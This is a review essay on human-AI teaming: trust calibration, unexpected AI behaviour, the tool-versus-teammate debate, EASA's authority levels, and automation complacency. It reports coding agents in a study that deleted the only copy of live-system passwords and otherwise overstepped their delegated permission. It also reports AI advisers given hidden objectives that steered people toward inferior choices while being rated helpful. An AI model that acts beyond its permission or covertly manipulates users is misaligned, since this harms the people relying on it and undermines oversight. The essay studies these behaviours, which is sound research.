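# Human-AI teaming: how interaction design handles unexpected AI behaviour

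## What is human-AI teaming, and what is unexpected behaviour?

Human-AI teaming is work in which at least one person and one AI system depend on each other to reach a common goal. Examples include a radiologist reading scans alongside an image-recognition system, and a programmer handing part of a job to an AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal the user has set. The term also names a research field, which draws on the psychology of human teams and on human factors, the applied science of how people perform when they work with machines. Human factors developed largely in aviation and process control, where people can die if an operator misunderstands a machine.

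Researchers agree on little beyond the outline of that definition. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, surveyed the literature, found no consistent definition and wrote their own. Their definition adds that the members have complementary abilities, that their roles shift as the work goes on, and that they need communication, trust and a shared picture of the situation. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, doubt that anyone could use such a list to tell a teammate from a tool. Of 252 papers they read, 111 used the phrase "human-AI teaming" only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the set-up further. Most of the 54 experiments they analysed paired one person with one AI system, often in a game, and in 18 of them the person's role was to accept or reject a recommendation.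 Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments into five main types of team and question whether findings carry over from one type to another.

### The basic terms

A team differs from a person using equipment because its members are interdependent. Two people carrying a wardrobe down a staircase are interdependent because neither can take a step without regard to the other. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, points out that a soldier may rely heavily on a map and still not form a team with it. Team psychologists grade interdependence by how closely members' actions interlock, from contributing separately and having the results added up to all working on the same thing at once. People disagree about whether software can ever deserve to be called a "teammate", but the interdependence exists whichever word is used.

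A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, when it succeeds and when it fails. For example, people who type on a phone learn that autocorrect fixes common words but gets surnames wrong, so they know to check surnames. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, lists four things teammates need a shared understanding of: the task, the equipment, each other's skills, and who does what. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Someone may know exactly how autocorrect behaves but misremember how a colleague spells her name, and so change a correct spelling to a wrong one.

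Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes these three levels from the engineer Mica Endsley, who called them perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a driver sees brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic is stopping, and expects the van behind to need room to stop. A surprise always means that projection failed, though the problem may have started earlier, for example when nobody saw a warning light.

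Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Most people trust weather forecasts this way, and will plan a picnic around tomorrow's forecast but not around one for ten days ahead. Too much trust leads to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong, while too little leads people to reject good advice. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experimental studies and concluded that teaming works best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust their reliance to fit. They did not grade the quality of individual studies, so their conclusion summarises what the field tends to report.

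The National Academies committee judged that a person and an AI system will outperform either alone only if the person can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input and control it in time. The last three conditions depend on the first, because it is hard to trust a system the right amount, and even harder to stop it in time, without being able to predict what it will do next.

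### From expected to unexpected behaviour

Wei Xu, a human factors psychologist at Zhejiang University, and colleagues gave an influential account of the problem in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff et al., 2021). They searched four databases for the ten years up to May 2021 and found about 890 papers on how people interact with AI. They grouped the problems in those papers into seven issues that they believe designers of ordinary software never had to face: machine behaviour, collaboration with the machine, machine intelligence, the explainability of its output, its autonomy, new kinds of user interface, and ethics. The first issue is a shift from machines that behave as their designers expect to machines that may not. Xu and colleagues describe their review as high-level and qualitative, and acknowledge that it may be incomplete. It does not estimate how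 often AI systems behave unexpectedly.

The shift rests on a contrast that Xu and colleagues draw between automation and AI-based autonomy. Automation, as they use the term, carries out well-defined tasks by fixed rules and produces the same result each time. Washing machines, lifts and office software are examples, and so is an aircraft autopilot, which leaves the pilot to take over in any situation it was not designed for. An autonomous system can learn, adapt and act in circumstances that its makers did not fully anticipate. Its results may not be deterministic, and they may change as it learns. Xu and colleagues admit that some of these traits belong to future AI and that other researchers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

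Their answer is a design goal they call human-controlled AI, in which a person makes the final decision. It is part of a wider approach, human-centred AI, which starts from human needs and keeps people in control of the system. Developers shape the system's behaviour before and after release by testing successive versions with its users, letting those users choose and label training examples, and retraining the system on their feedback. The group has kept this position as the technology has changed. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that even the most capable agents should not have final authority over decisions.

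The contrast with conventional machines is weak, but the goal does not depend on it. Later in the same paper, Xu and colleagues describe decades of research on "automation surprise", an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Those studies concern aircraft and nuclear plants that ran on conventional rules. Xu and colleagues argue, citing early studies, that autonomous systems may surprise operators more strongly. The difference is then one of degree, since conventional machines also behave in ways people do not expect.

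In a more recent case, a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, with the option of first requesting confirmation from the company. Waymo told the trade publication Smart Cities Dive that it received more requests than it could handle. The cars did handle 7,000 dark signals successfully, by Waymo's count in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Robotaxis run on learned software, so this is not purely an example of older automation. But by Waymo's account, the jam occurred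 because a safeguard its engineers had designed generated more requests than they had foreseen.

Determinism is also a poor guide. A shuffled playlist is random, but its order doesn't surprise anyone. A language model set to pick its most probable next word every time is deterministic in theory, yet its user still can't know what it will write. Autonomy isn't unique to AI either. The National Academies committee gives the example of a spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain faults, which is highly autonomous but needs no AI.

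So it makes more sense to define unexpected behaviour as behaviour that departs from what the person working with the system predicted, whether or not it is an error. On this definition, a change in either the system's behaviour or the person's predictions can lead to unexpected behaviour. The same action can surprise a new user but not the engineer who built the system. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, similarly argues that an agent may pass every technical test and still fail the user by doing the task in a way the user did not expect.

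Xu's contrast still partly holds. A surprised pilot can look up the rule an autopilot followed after landing because an engineer wrote it down, but nobody wrote down the rule a neural network uses to tell a tumour from a shadow. AI also creates the gap in new ways, which need separate treatment because they require different fixes.

### Four kinds of unexpected behaviour

**Errors.** A hospital installs a diagnostic model that performed well at another hospital, and it begins to misread scans. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses this move between hospitals to illustrate inputs unlike the training data. Call the training population P, the new population Q, and the model's average error on each R(P) and R(Q). Then

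R(Q) = R(P) + [R(Q) − R(P)]

Tests at the first hospital measure only R(P). They put no limit on the bracketed term, which is how much worse the model does after the move, so a model that was perfect on P may do badly on Q. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides such shifts into three types. The inputs may change, as when the new hospital has a different scanner. The frequency of each answer may change, as when a disease becomes more common. Or the right answer for a given input may change, as when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

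Randomness causes another kind of error. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Most providers set it to 1.0 by default, which allows plenty of variation, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). Setting it to 0 should remove the variation, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services still give differing answers at that setting. Someone who suspects a random error can run the request several times and compare the answers. Repeated runs would do little for the hospital, whose model may make the same mistake every time. It needs to test the model on its own patients, and probably needs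 new training data from them.

Unexpected AI behaviour can be correct. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on theoretical physics problems for which experts had supplied solutions. The graders at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases. The surprise came from a wrong mental model of the task, so the physicists could have been surprised even if they had understood the AI perfectly.

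The system needs no repair here, but to check its work the person needs the steps of the derivation, a second expert, and enough time to use both before overruling it. This case also exposes a weakness in the advice to retrain on user feedback, because training Astra on the first round of marks would have taught it the experts' mistakes. Xu and colleagues write of avoiding "biased and unexpected machine behaviors" as if the two belonged together, but a system can correct its users only if it sometimes does things they did not foresee.

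**Changes after an update.** An update can make a person's previously accurate mental model of a system wrong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users found that their usual ways of phrasing requests worked less well (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026). OpenAI had announced that change, but some changes are unannounced, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) explains how little information users may have about them. A provider can retrain the model or change the standing instructions, the safety filters or the routing that decides which model answers, all without changing the product name. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the version behind it several times. Two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published a central list showing which dated version each such name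 currently refers to.

An update can improve a model overall and still break something a particular user relied on. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and one jump between generations, on six benchmarks. Average accuracy can rise even as the new version gets some questions wrong that the old one got right, and no single signal available at the time of answering predicted which ones. Neither better training data nor clearer instructions would have spared these users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on a fixed version where the provider allows it, rerunning one's own tests after every update, and keeping a few test cases whose answers reveal a change in the model's behaviour. Staying on a fixed version only delays the problem if the provider later retires it. Abraham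 and Bucknall chiefly ask for a public announcement, which tells people that their habits may be out of date but not which ones.

**Acts outside what the user delegated.** Delegation means giving an AI agent authority to carry out a task, including some discretion over how. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls it a "boundary violation" when an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) presented participants with a scripted day of errands in which the agent phoned an airport without being asked and read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

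Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. The agents were capable enough and did clear the rubbish, but they misjudged the extent of their permission. Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if the request does not authorise it, even implicitly, and if it either changes something or reads a location the researchers had marked as sensitive.

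Vague instructions cause much of this unexpected behaviour. People often leave their requests underspecified, and models tend to comply at once instead of asking what the person meant, according to *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026). Qu and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by running the same scenarios with and without a paragraph spelling out what the user had consented to. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. The scenarios were built to contain traps, so the 17.1% figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

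Few people will keep spelling everything out, since they rarely think to list what an agent must not touch. The alternatives are to restrict what the agent can reach or to have it request approval before acting (escalation). OpenHands, the only agent product in the study that requests approval by default, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model it used, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. But someone must be free to answer each request, and Waymo could not keep up with requests on the night of the San Francisco blackout.

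## Should AI be a teammate or a tool?

Human factors researchers disagree about whether people should think of AI systems as teammates or tools. Part of the disagreement is only about vocabulary, and Xu and colleagues hold that a system can be both. But the word a designer chooses affects the product. A designer building a teammate will probably give the system its own share of the work and a way to discuss that work, and may let it start tasks without being asked, while one building a tool will put more effort into controls and displays and leave the initiative with the user.

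### The case for teammates

The usual argument for calling AI a teammate starts from interdependence. Researchers often take their definition of a human-AI team from a 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues, although that review is about "human-autonomy teaming". Hughes and Habli trace its idea of a team to the psychology of human groups, but a definition based on interdependence doesn't require every member to be human. There is also a practical motive, since people form teams because some jobs are too complex for one person. In *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, Blaha and Morris (2023) cite a 2020 paper by Seeber and colleagues for the hope that machines will take on part of such jobs and bring skills that people lack.

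McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, put this question to an online group of human factors researchers. Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, answered that machines can be teammates in the way animals can, and that it may help to think of them as "members of another species". The standard example is a search-and-rescue dog. The handler depends on the dog to smell buried people, but nobody expects it to understand the rescue plan or run the operation. A designer who followed the analogy would give the machine a distinct job and a few clear signals, and have it train with its users, but wouldn't need to give it a face or a personality. Cooke adds that calling machines teammates lets designers draw on what psychologists know about assembling, developing and measuring teams.

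Christopher Miller, another contributor to the discussion, focuses less on what machines are like than on how people treat them. He argues that people respond socially to complicated machines whether or not anyone invites them to. Miller blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but he would be more likely to blame a robot that spoiled a shared job. If users are going to treat some systems as teammates anyway, designers need to know which features encourage this.

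### The case for tools

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that people may reject robots as teammates because robots lack human-like mental models and a sense of self. Good human teammates use both. A theatre nurse warns the surgeon about a bleed because she can tell that he hasn't seen it, and she calls for help because she knows what she can't do alone. Cooke's dog example weakens the objection, since handlers trust dogs that have little in the way of human-like mental models or a sense of self. But a handler may work with the same dog for years, while a company can replace the model behind an AI system overnight.

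Groom and Nass wrote long before language models could discuss a plan and state what they thought the user wanted. These abilities answer part of the objection, but models still have difficulty judging what a user would allow, as the coding agents did when they deleted the password backup.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to treating AI as a teammate for a reason that would still apply if machines improved. In *Human-Centered AI*, a talk to a workshop on human-AI teaming for the US Air Force's research laboratories, Shneiderman (2021) argued that "only humans are liable, legally and morally". He offered designers other models. "Supertools" extend what a person can do, like search-box autocompletion or a trader's Bloomberg terminal. "Tele-bots" are machines that people operate from a distance, such as NASA's Mars rovers and the da Vinci surgical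 system, whose instruments the surgeon guides from a console. "Active appliances", which include dishwashers and pacemakers, run by themselves once someone has set them up.

Shneiderman wants people to have control without giving up automation. The 1986 edition of his textbook, *Designing the User Interface*, treated automation and human control as a trade-off. By the 2016 edition, the book treated them as separate axes, and a design could score high on both. For example, a digital camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. But the photographer sees the result immediately and can take another picture. Combining the two is harder with an agent that works through forty steps while its user is in a meeting, because checking each step takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

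"Tool" can mislead as well. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University argued in McCarthy's discussion that once a machine turns data into a conclusion, it affects how its user thinks, and that calling it a tool hides this. For example, a doctor who starts by reading a program's list of likely diagnoses may consider fewer alternatives. Rayo prefers to start from the joint activity, meaning what people and machines must together detect, make sense of and respond to.

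### Co-pilots and sidekicks

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz defend "co-pilot" as a term between "teammate" and "tool" in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM. Both work for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under that name. Like a teammate, their co-pilot converses fluently, has some agency and backs the pilot up, but the pilot assigns and withdraws its tasks, makes the critical decisions and has final responsibility for the flight. For designers, this means a clear hierarchy with the human in charge. Sellen and Horvitz concede that human oversight won't always improve the outcome, since machines may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. They want it mainly so that someone is accountable for weighing the evidence and the consequences. They would let users choose to supervise less where stakes are low and people understand the system's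 behaviour well.

The co-pilot in Sellen and Horvitz's metaphor follows the captain's direction but is also a backup, and those duties conflict when the captain is wrong. They cite the 1977 Tenerife collision, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their captain was a contributing factor. An AI system modelled on a good co-pilot would therefore sometimes need to object, even if it never took the controls.

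*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a different metaphor for AI, the sidekick of popular fiction. Sidekicks do some of the work themselves and help the hero do the rest. In aircraft maintenance, for example, a sidekick might order a part without help but only display the right page of the manual while the mechanic fits the part. Designers can use this distinction to decide the AI's role in each task, whereas "teammate" describes the whole system at once. The paper applies the metaphor to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and claims that it led to design ideas that earlier approaches could not have produced. Testing this strong claim would mean giving the same problems to designers working from another metaphor.

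Others treat the choice as a matter of degree, as in the title of *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making. Joseph Lyons, who had published a model of "teammate-likeness" in 2018, told McCarthy's group that many machines are tools but may sometimes be teammate-like.

### What users want, and what the label does to them

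Blaha and colleagues asked over 1,100 users of commercial smart technology what would make it a good teammate. The users rated the importance of 116 characteristics from 1 to 7. A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike, reduced these to seven factors. Being reliable, competent and communicative came first, with a median of 5.90. Common goals followed, then help with thinking, predictability, a sensible division of the work, and transparency. Human-like relationship building came last at 4.47, still above the middle of the scale. People who valued it more were more likely to see their technology as a teammate.

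These ratings support Cooke's view that a machine can be a good teammate without being much like a person. However, they record what people believe makes a good teammate, which may differ from what makes a team perform well. One of the 116 characteristics was "My teammate never does anything unexpected". Few human colleagues would meet that standard, and Blaha and Morris judged in 2023 that machine learning didn't meet it either. They also cite a laboratory study in which people could predict an accurate image classifier's behaviour only 73% of the time after a session with it.

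Calling a system a teammate may make people rely on it more without making it any better. Nass, Fogg and Moon found in the 1990s that people who believed their results depended partly on a computer's conformed to it more, rated its information more highly and were more open to its influence. Blaha and Morris warn that this may be undesirable where errors have serious consequences, and that teammate-like design can create a gap between what a system seems able to do and what it can do. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, pointed McCarthy's group to a 2014 experiment in which a self-driving car gained people's trust when it had a human name and voice. She considers the effect fragile because the illusion breaks as soon as the agent does something mindless. If so, a friendly persona could lead people to trust a system too much until it first surprises them, and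 too little afterwards.

*What's in a Name?* (2026), published in the journal Human Factors, observes that use of the term "teammate" has outpaced the evidence about it. The paper compares three roles for an AI system, "teammate", "support" and "tool", and examines how each affects people's acceptance of it. It proposes that the roles affect acceptance through mind perception, which is how far people credit the system with agency (the capacity to plan and act) and with conscious experience. Users may hand more work to a system they credit with agency, and may hesitate to correct one they credit with feelings. Acceptance is a limited measure of success, since people can readily accept a system that they then trust too much.

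### Five kinds of team

Experiments on "human-AI teams" may not show whether the teammate approach works, because the phrase covers very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli found this when they searched three databases for the phrase and narrowed 552 records to 53 papers, which reported 54 studies. They excluded four other experiments because no AI was involved. They then compared the studies on four features: how the members' work fits together, whether members could swap roles, who leads, and how information flows. Five types of arrangement account for 42 of the 54 studies.

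| Type | Members | How they work | Who leads | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | One person, one AI | In turn, in different roles | One member | The AI suggests a dog's breed and the person decides | 18 |
| Ad hoc Dependency | Three or more | All together, in different roles | Shared | A pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator photograph targets | 11 |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in different roles that the task requires | One member | A person directs an AI cook in the game *Overcooked* | 6 |
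| Paired Equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in the same role | Shared | Both drive cars and score goals in the game *Rocket League* | 4 |
| Group Equanimity | Three or more | All together, in the same role | Shared | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers | 3 |

The AI Assistant and Paired Equanimity types have almost nothing in common. An experiment on sharing the lead in *Rocket League* offers little to a radiologist who always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli therefore doubt that findings transfer between types, and they warn that reviews which pool all the studies may give advice that fits none of them. They base this on how the teams are built and did not compare results across types. Only one of the two did the classifying, and their search left out papers that use only the term "human-autonomy teaming", the subject of O'Neill's review. Even so,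 anyone citing "research on human-AI teams" should say which kind of team the research involved.

Hughes and Habli also considered applying the field's own definition strictly, so that the AI had to have unique abilities and people had to see it as a teammate. They would drop the AI Assistant studies because the AI in them is hard to tell from a tool, and both Equanimity types because the members are interchangeable. That would remove 25 studies, or 46%. The roles in the full set also show that much of the experimental evidence on AI teammates is about AI advisers. The AI advised others in 32 studies and managed them in two, whereas people managed in 20 and advised in four.

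### Which disagreements are about words

A dispute is about words if swapping them would change nothing about the system. If Cooke called the da Vinci robot a teammate, the surgeon would still guide every instrument. She says the term doesn't put machines in control, so she and Shneiderman don't conflict on that point. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University would drop both labels and ask whether people have an accurate mental model of the system. If he introduces an uncle who understands speech perfectly but sometimes can't find his words since a stroke, listeners adjust and wait for him. Users of an AI agent need similar facts about it, including its plans and assumptions, whatever they call it.

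One of the disagreements that remain after the swap is about authority, meaning what the system may do without approval. Shneiderman's tele-bot carries out an operator's directions. McCarthy's autonomous teammate makes decisions within a set domain and responds to problems nobody foresaw. If a delivery robot finds its route blocked, a tele-bot waits for instructions, while an autonomous teammate finds another way. The teammate is more useful when the operator is busy, but it is also more likely to end up somewhere the operator didn't expect.

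Shneiderman, Sellen and Horvitz all want a person to be answerable for the result, but that person may not be the right one. Sellen and Horvitz cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who has observed that human operators take most of the blame for accidents even when the system was poorly designed. Holding the user responsible is fair only if the user had the information and time to prevent the mistake. Calling the AI a "teammate" may instead encourage users to blame the machine, as Miller would blame the robot, when the fault lies with them or with the company that built it.

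Initiative means raising a problem, making a suggestion or starting a task without being asked, and it is easy to confuse with authority. A spelling checker that only underlines words has initiative, because it interrupts uninvited, but it has no authority to change the text. An autopilot that holds a set altitude has authority over the controls but no initiative. The lesson of Tenerife concerns initiative, since a junior officer doesn't need command of the aircraft to speak up. Designers could let an AI system object freely but give it very little authority to act, an arrangement that neither "tool" nor "teammate" quite describes. None of the studies that Hughes and Habli examined required the person and the AI to settle a conflict between opposing positions, so experiments offer designers little help with this.

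### How Europe's aviation regulator draws the line

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) needs a distinction that manufacturers can apply, so its March 2024 guidance classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, "assistance to human", the system may inform or advise, but the person makes every decision and performs every action. At Level 2, "human-AI teaming", the system can select and carry out actions by itself, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, "advanced automation", the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

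How human-like a system seems does not affect whether it counts as Level 1 (assistance) or Level 2 (teaming). A chatty assistant that recommends diverting to another airport is Level 1, while a silent program that adjusts the throttle under a pilot's supervision is Level 2. By this standard, most of the AI Assistant experiments would count as assistance, not teaming.

EASA divides Level 2 by how the user and the system share the work. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration (2B), the user and the system share a goal and can reassign tasks between them as the situation changes, which makes communication essential. In EASA's example, the AI manages speed during a descent, including the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim. Only one of them can hold a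 given task at a time. Both 2A and 2B systems have a fixed set of tasks they can be given, so a 2B system can take over a task during the flight only if that task was already in the set.

EASA has since changed the wording. Its draft of the next version, released in June with comments due by 12 August, calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" (EASA, 2026). The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the draft, reports that "human-AI teaming" now refers to 2B alone. A paper that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September uses the new name for Level 2 and lists a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background. Level 2 still centres on automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. Binding rules are still to come. EASA has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, and in September Ryan (2026),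 in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that it was moving toward requirements for each area of aviation.

People who build AI assistants for aviation aren't sure they need a teammate. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova et al., 2025) describes a workshop for twenty people from a European project on digital assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. One of the main questions the workshop identified was whether to aim for teaming or use AI merely as a tool, and the researchers concluded that current automation falls short of what effective teaming requires. The workshop lasted 25 minutes and covered a single project, so it is better evidence of what developers worry about than of what the technology can do.

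In EASA's scheme, authority shifts to the AI sooner than responsibility does. In its 2024 guidance, EASA leaves accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, and says Level 3 will need separate thought. During the example descent, the pilot therefore remains accountable for a speed that the AI is managing, and is supposed to leave the throttles alone unless something goes wrong. In its September paper, EASA acknowledges that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the role expected of that person is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. The pilot's role in the descent is realistic only if the pilot can notice in time that the AI has the speed wrong.

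## Do people notice when their AI partner is wrong?

People often don't notice when their AI partner is wrong, and they are more likely to miss a mistake when the AI is usually right. A pilot who has watched an AI manage the speed correctly on hundreds of descents has little reason to check the next one more closely.

### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

Engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator whatever they can't automate, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued that operators who seldom do the work by hand lose the skill they would need in an emergency, and that watching for a rare fault exhausts them. They therefore need more training than before, even though the machine does most of the work.

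Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, fades over a long watch. In a related problem that human factors researchers call complacency, people detect fewer malfunctions when an automated system does a job than when they do it themselves. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that flagged possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

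The controllers made an error of omission because they didn't look for themselves when the device gave no alert. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction. In another study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

Some complacency is a reasonable response to a reliable machine. Suppose that an AI system's report is wrong with probability p, that a check takes time c and always finds the mistake, and that a missed mistake takes time L to put right. Checking saves time on average only if

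pL > c

If c is five minutes and L is four hours, checking saves time when more than about 2% of reports are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, a person would save time by not checking. But people estimate the error rate, p, from the mistakes they notice. Someone who catches half of them will think the error rate is half what it is, check less, catch fewer, and trust the system even more. People may also underestimate L, because most mistakes are easy to fix but a few are not, such as when the coding agents deleted the only copy of some passwords.

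Expertise only partly protects people from being misled. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. The same article describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listing prices of houses. The altered prices influenced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

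### Experts who followed a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of how far experts defer to an AI agent and whether their own accounts reveal it. Anthropic ran the trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They estimated whether an advisory service made farms more productive, then recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

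*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the analysis, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating cost, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. Such choices can determine the answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites researchers who used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Those who opposed immigration tended to conclude that it does, while those who favoured it tended to conclude the opposite.

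For each participant and decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They therefore picked a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Without any influence from the agent, the difference would have been about zero.

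This is evidence of deference, but not of error or overreliance, because neither option was wrong. If the agent had always recommended the better option, participants who agreed with it might have reached the same view by themselves. But a coin flip that participants couldn't see determined each recommendation, so independent judgement can't explain why they kept agreeing.

Deferring on a close call can be sensible, since it saves time and either option will do, but several close calls together can decide the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A fifth coin flip set the agent's lean on the recommendation itself. That lean had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

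When Herdağdelen and colleagues questioned participants afterwards, they mostly remembered what they had decided, and over half saw the recommendation as more theirs than the agent's. In explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The rest may still have known that it influenced them, because people asked to justify a decision usually give their reasons without saying who suggested them. But a manager reading those explanations couldn't tell which judgements the analyst had made independently.

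The order of the conversation may explain part of the effect. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The trial used one task with synthetic data, participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and the agent was instructed to take a side. Even without that instruction, the agent favoured certain choices. In a separate check, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Many analysts who use the same model might therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. But IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in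 method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

People can also fail to notice when advice really is worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds roughly five- to eightfold that people would prefer an inferior option. Over three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. The neutral adviser got higher ratings, so a few people may have sensed a problem.

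### When do a person and an AI do better together?

A person who misses some of the AI's errors may still add enough to make the partnership worthwhile. Researchers test this by comparing the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Complementary performance, which some papers call synergy, means that the pair does better than either one alone. Augmentation means only that the pair does better than the person alone.

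*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences are given in g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23). The losses were in tasks that involved choosing among options, and gains were greater in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Pairs also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI.

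Simple arithmetic shows how a pair can do worse than its better member. Suppose the AI alone is right in a share A of cases, and the person accepts its answer except in a share d of cases, where they overrule it. Among those overruled cases, the person's answer is right in a share q and the AI's in a share r. The pair's accuracy is then

A + d(q − r)

A person helps only if they are right more often than the AI in the cases where they overrule it. If an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person overrules it ten times, four of them correctly, the pair scores 88. The person has corrected four mistakes but replaced six right answers with wrong ones. As the AI improves, the person has to choose more carefully when to disagree.

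Vaccaro and colleagues mostly pooled experiments on AI that predates today's generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research group, found a similar pattern. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, and fell short of the better partner by 0.35 across the 171 results that also included a test of the AI alone. The 95% confidence interval for that shortfall (0.18 to 0.52) includes the 2024 figure, so this isn't clear evidence that pairs have got worse. Over 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

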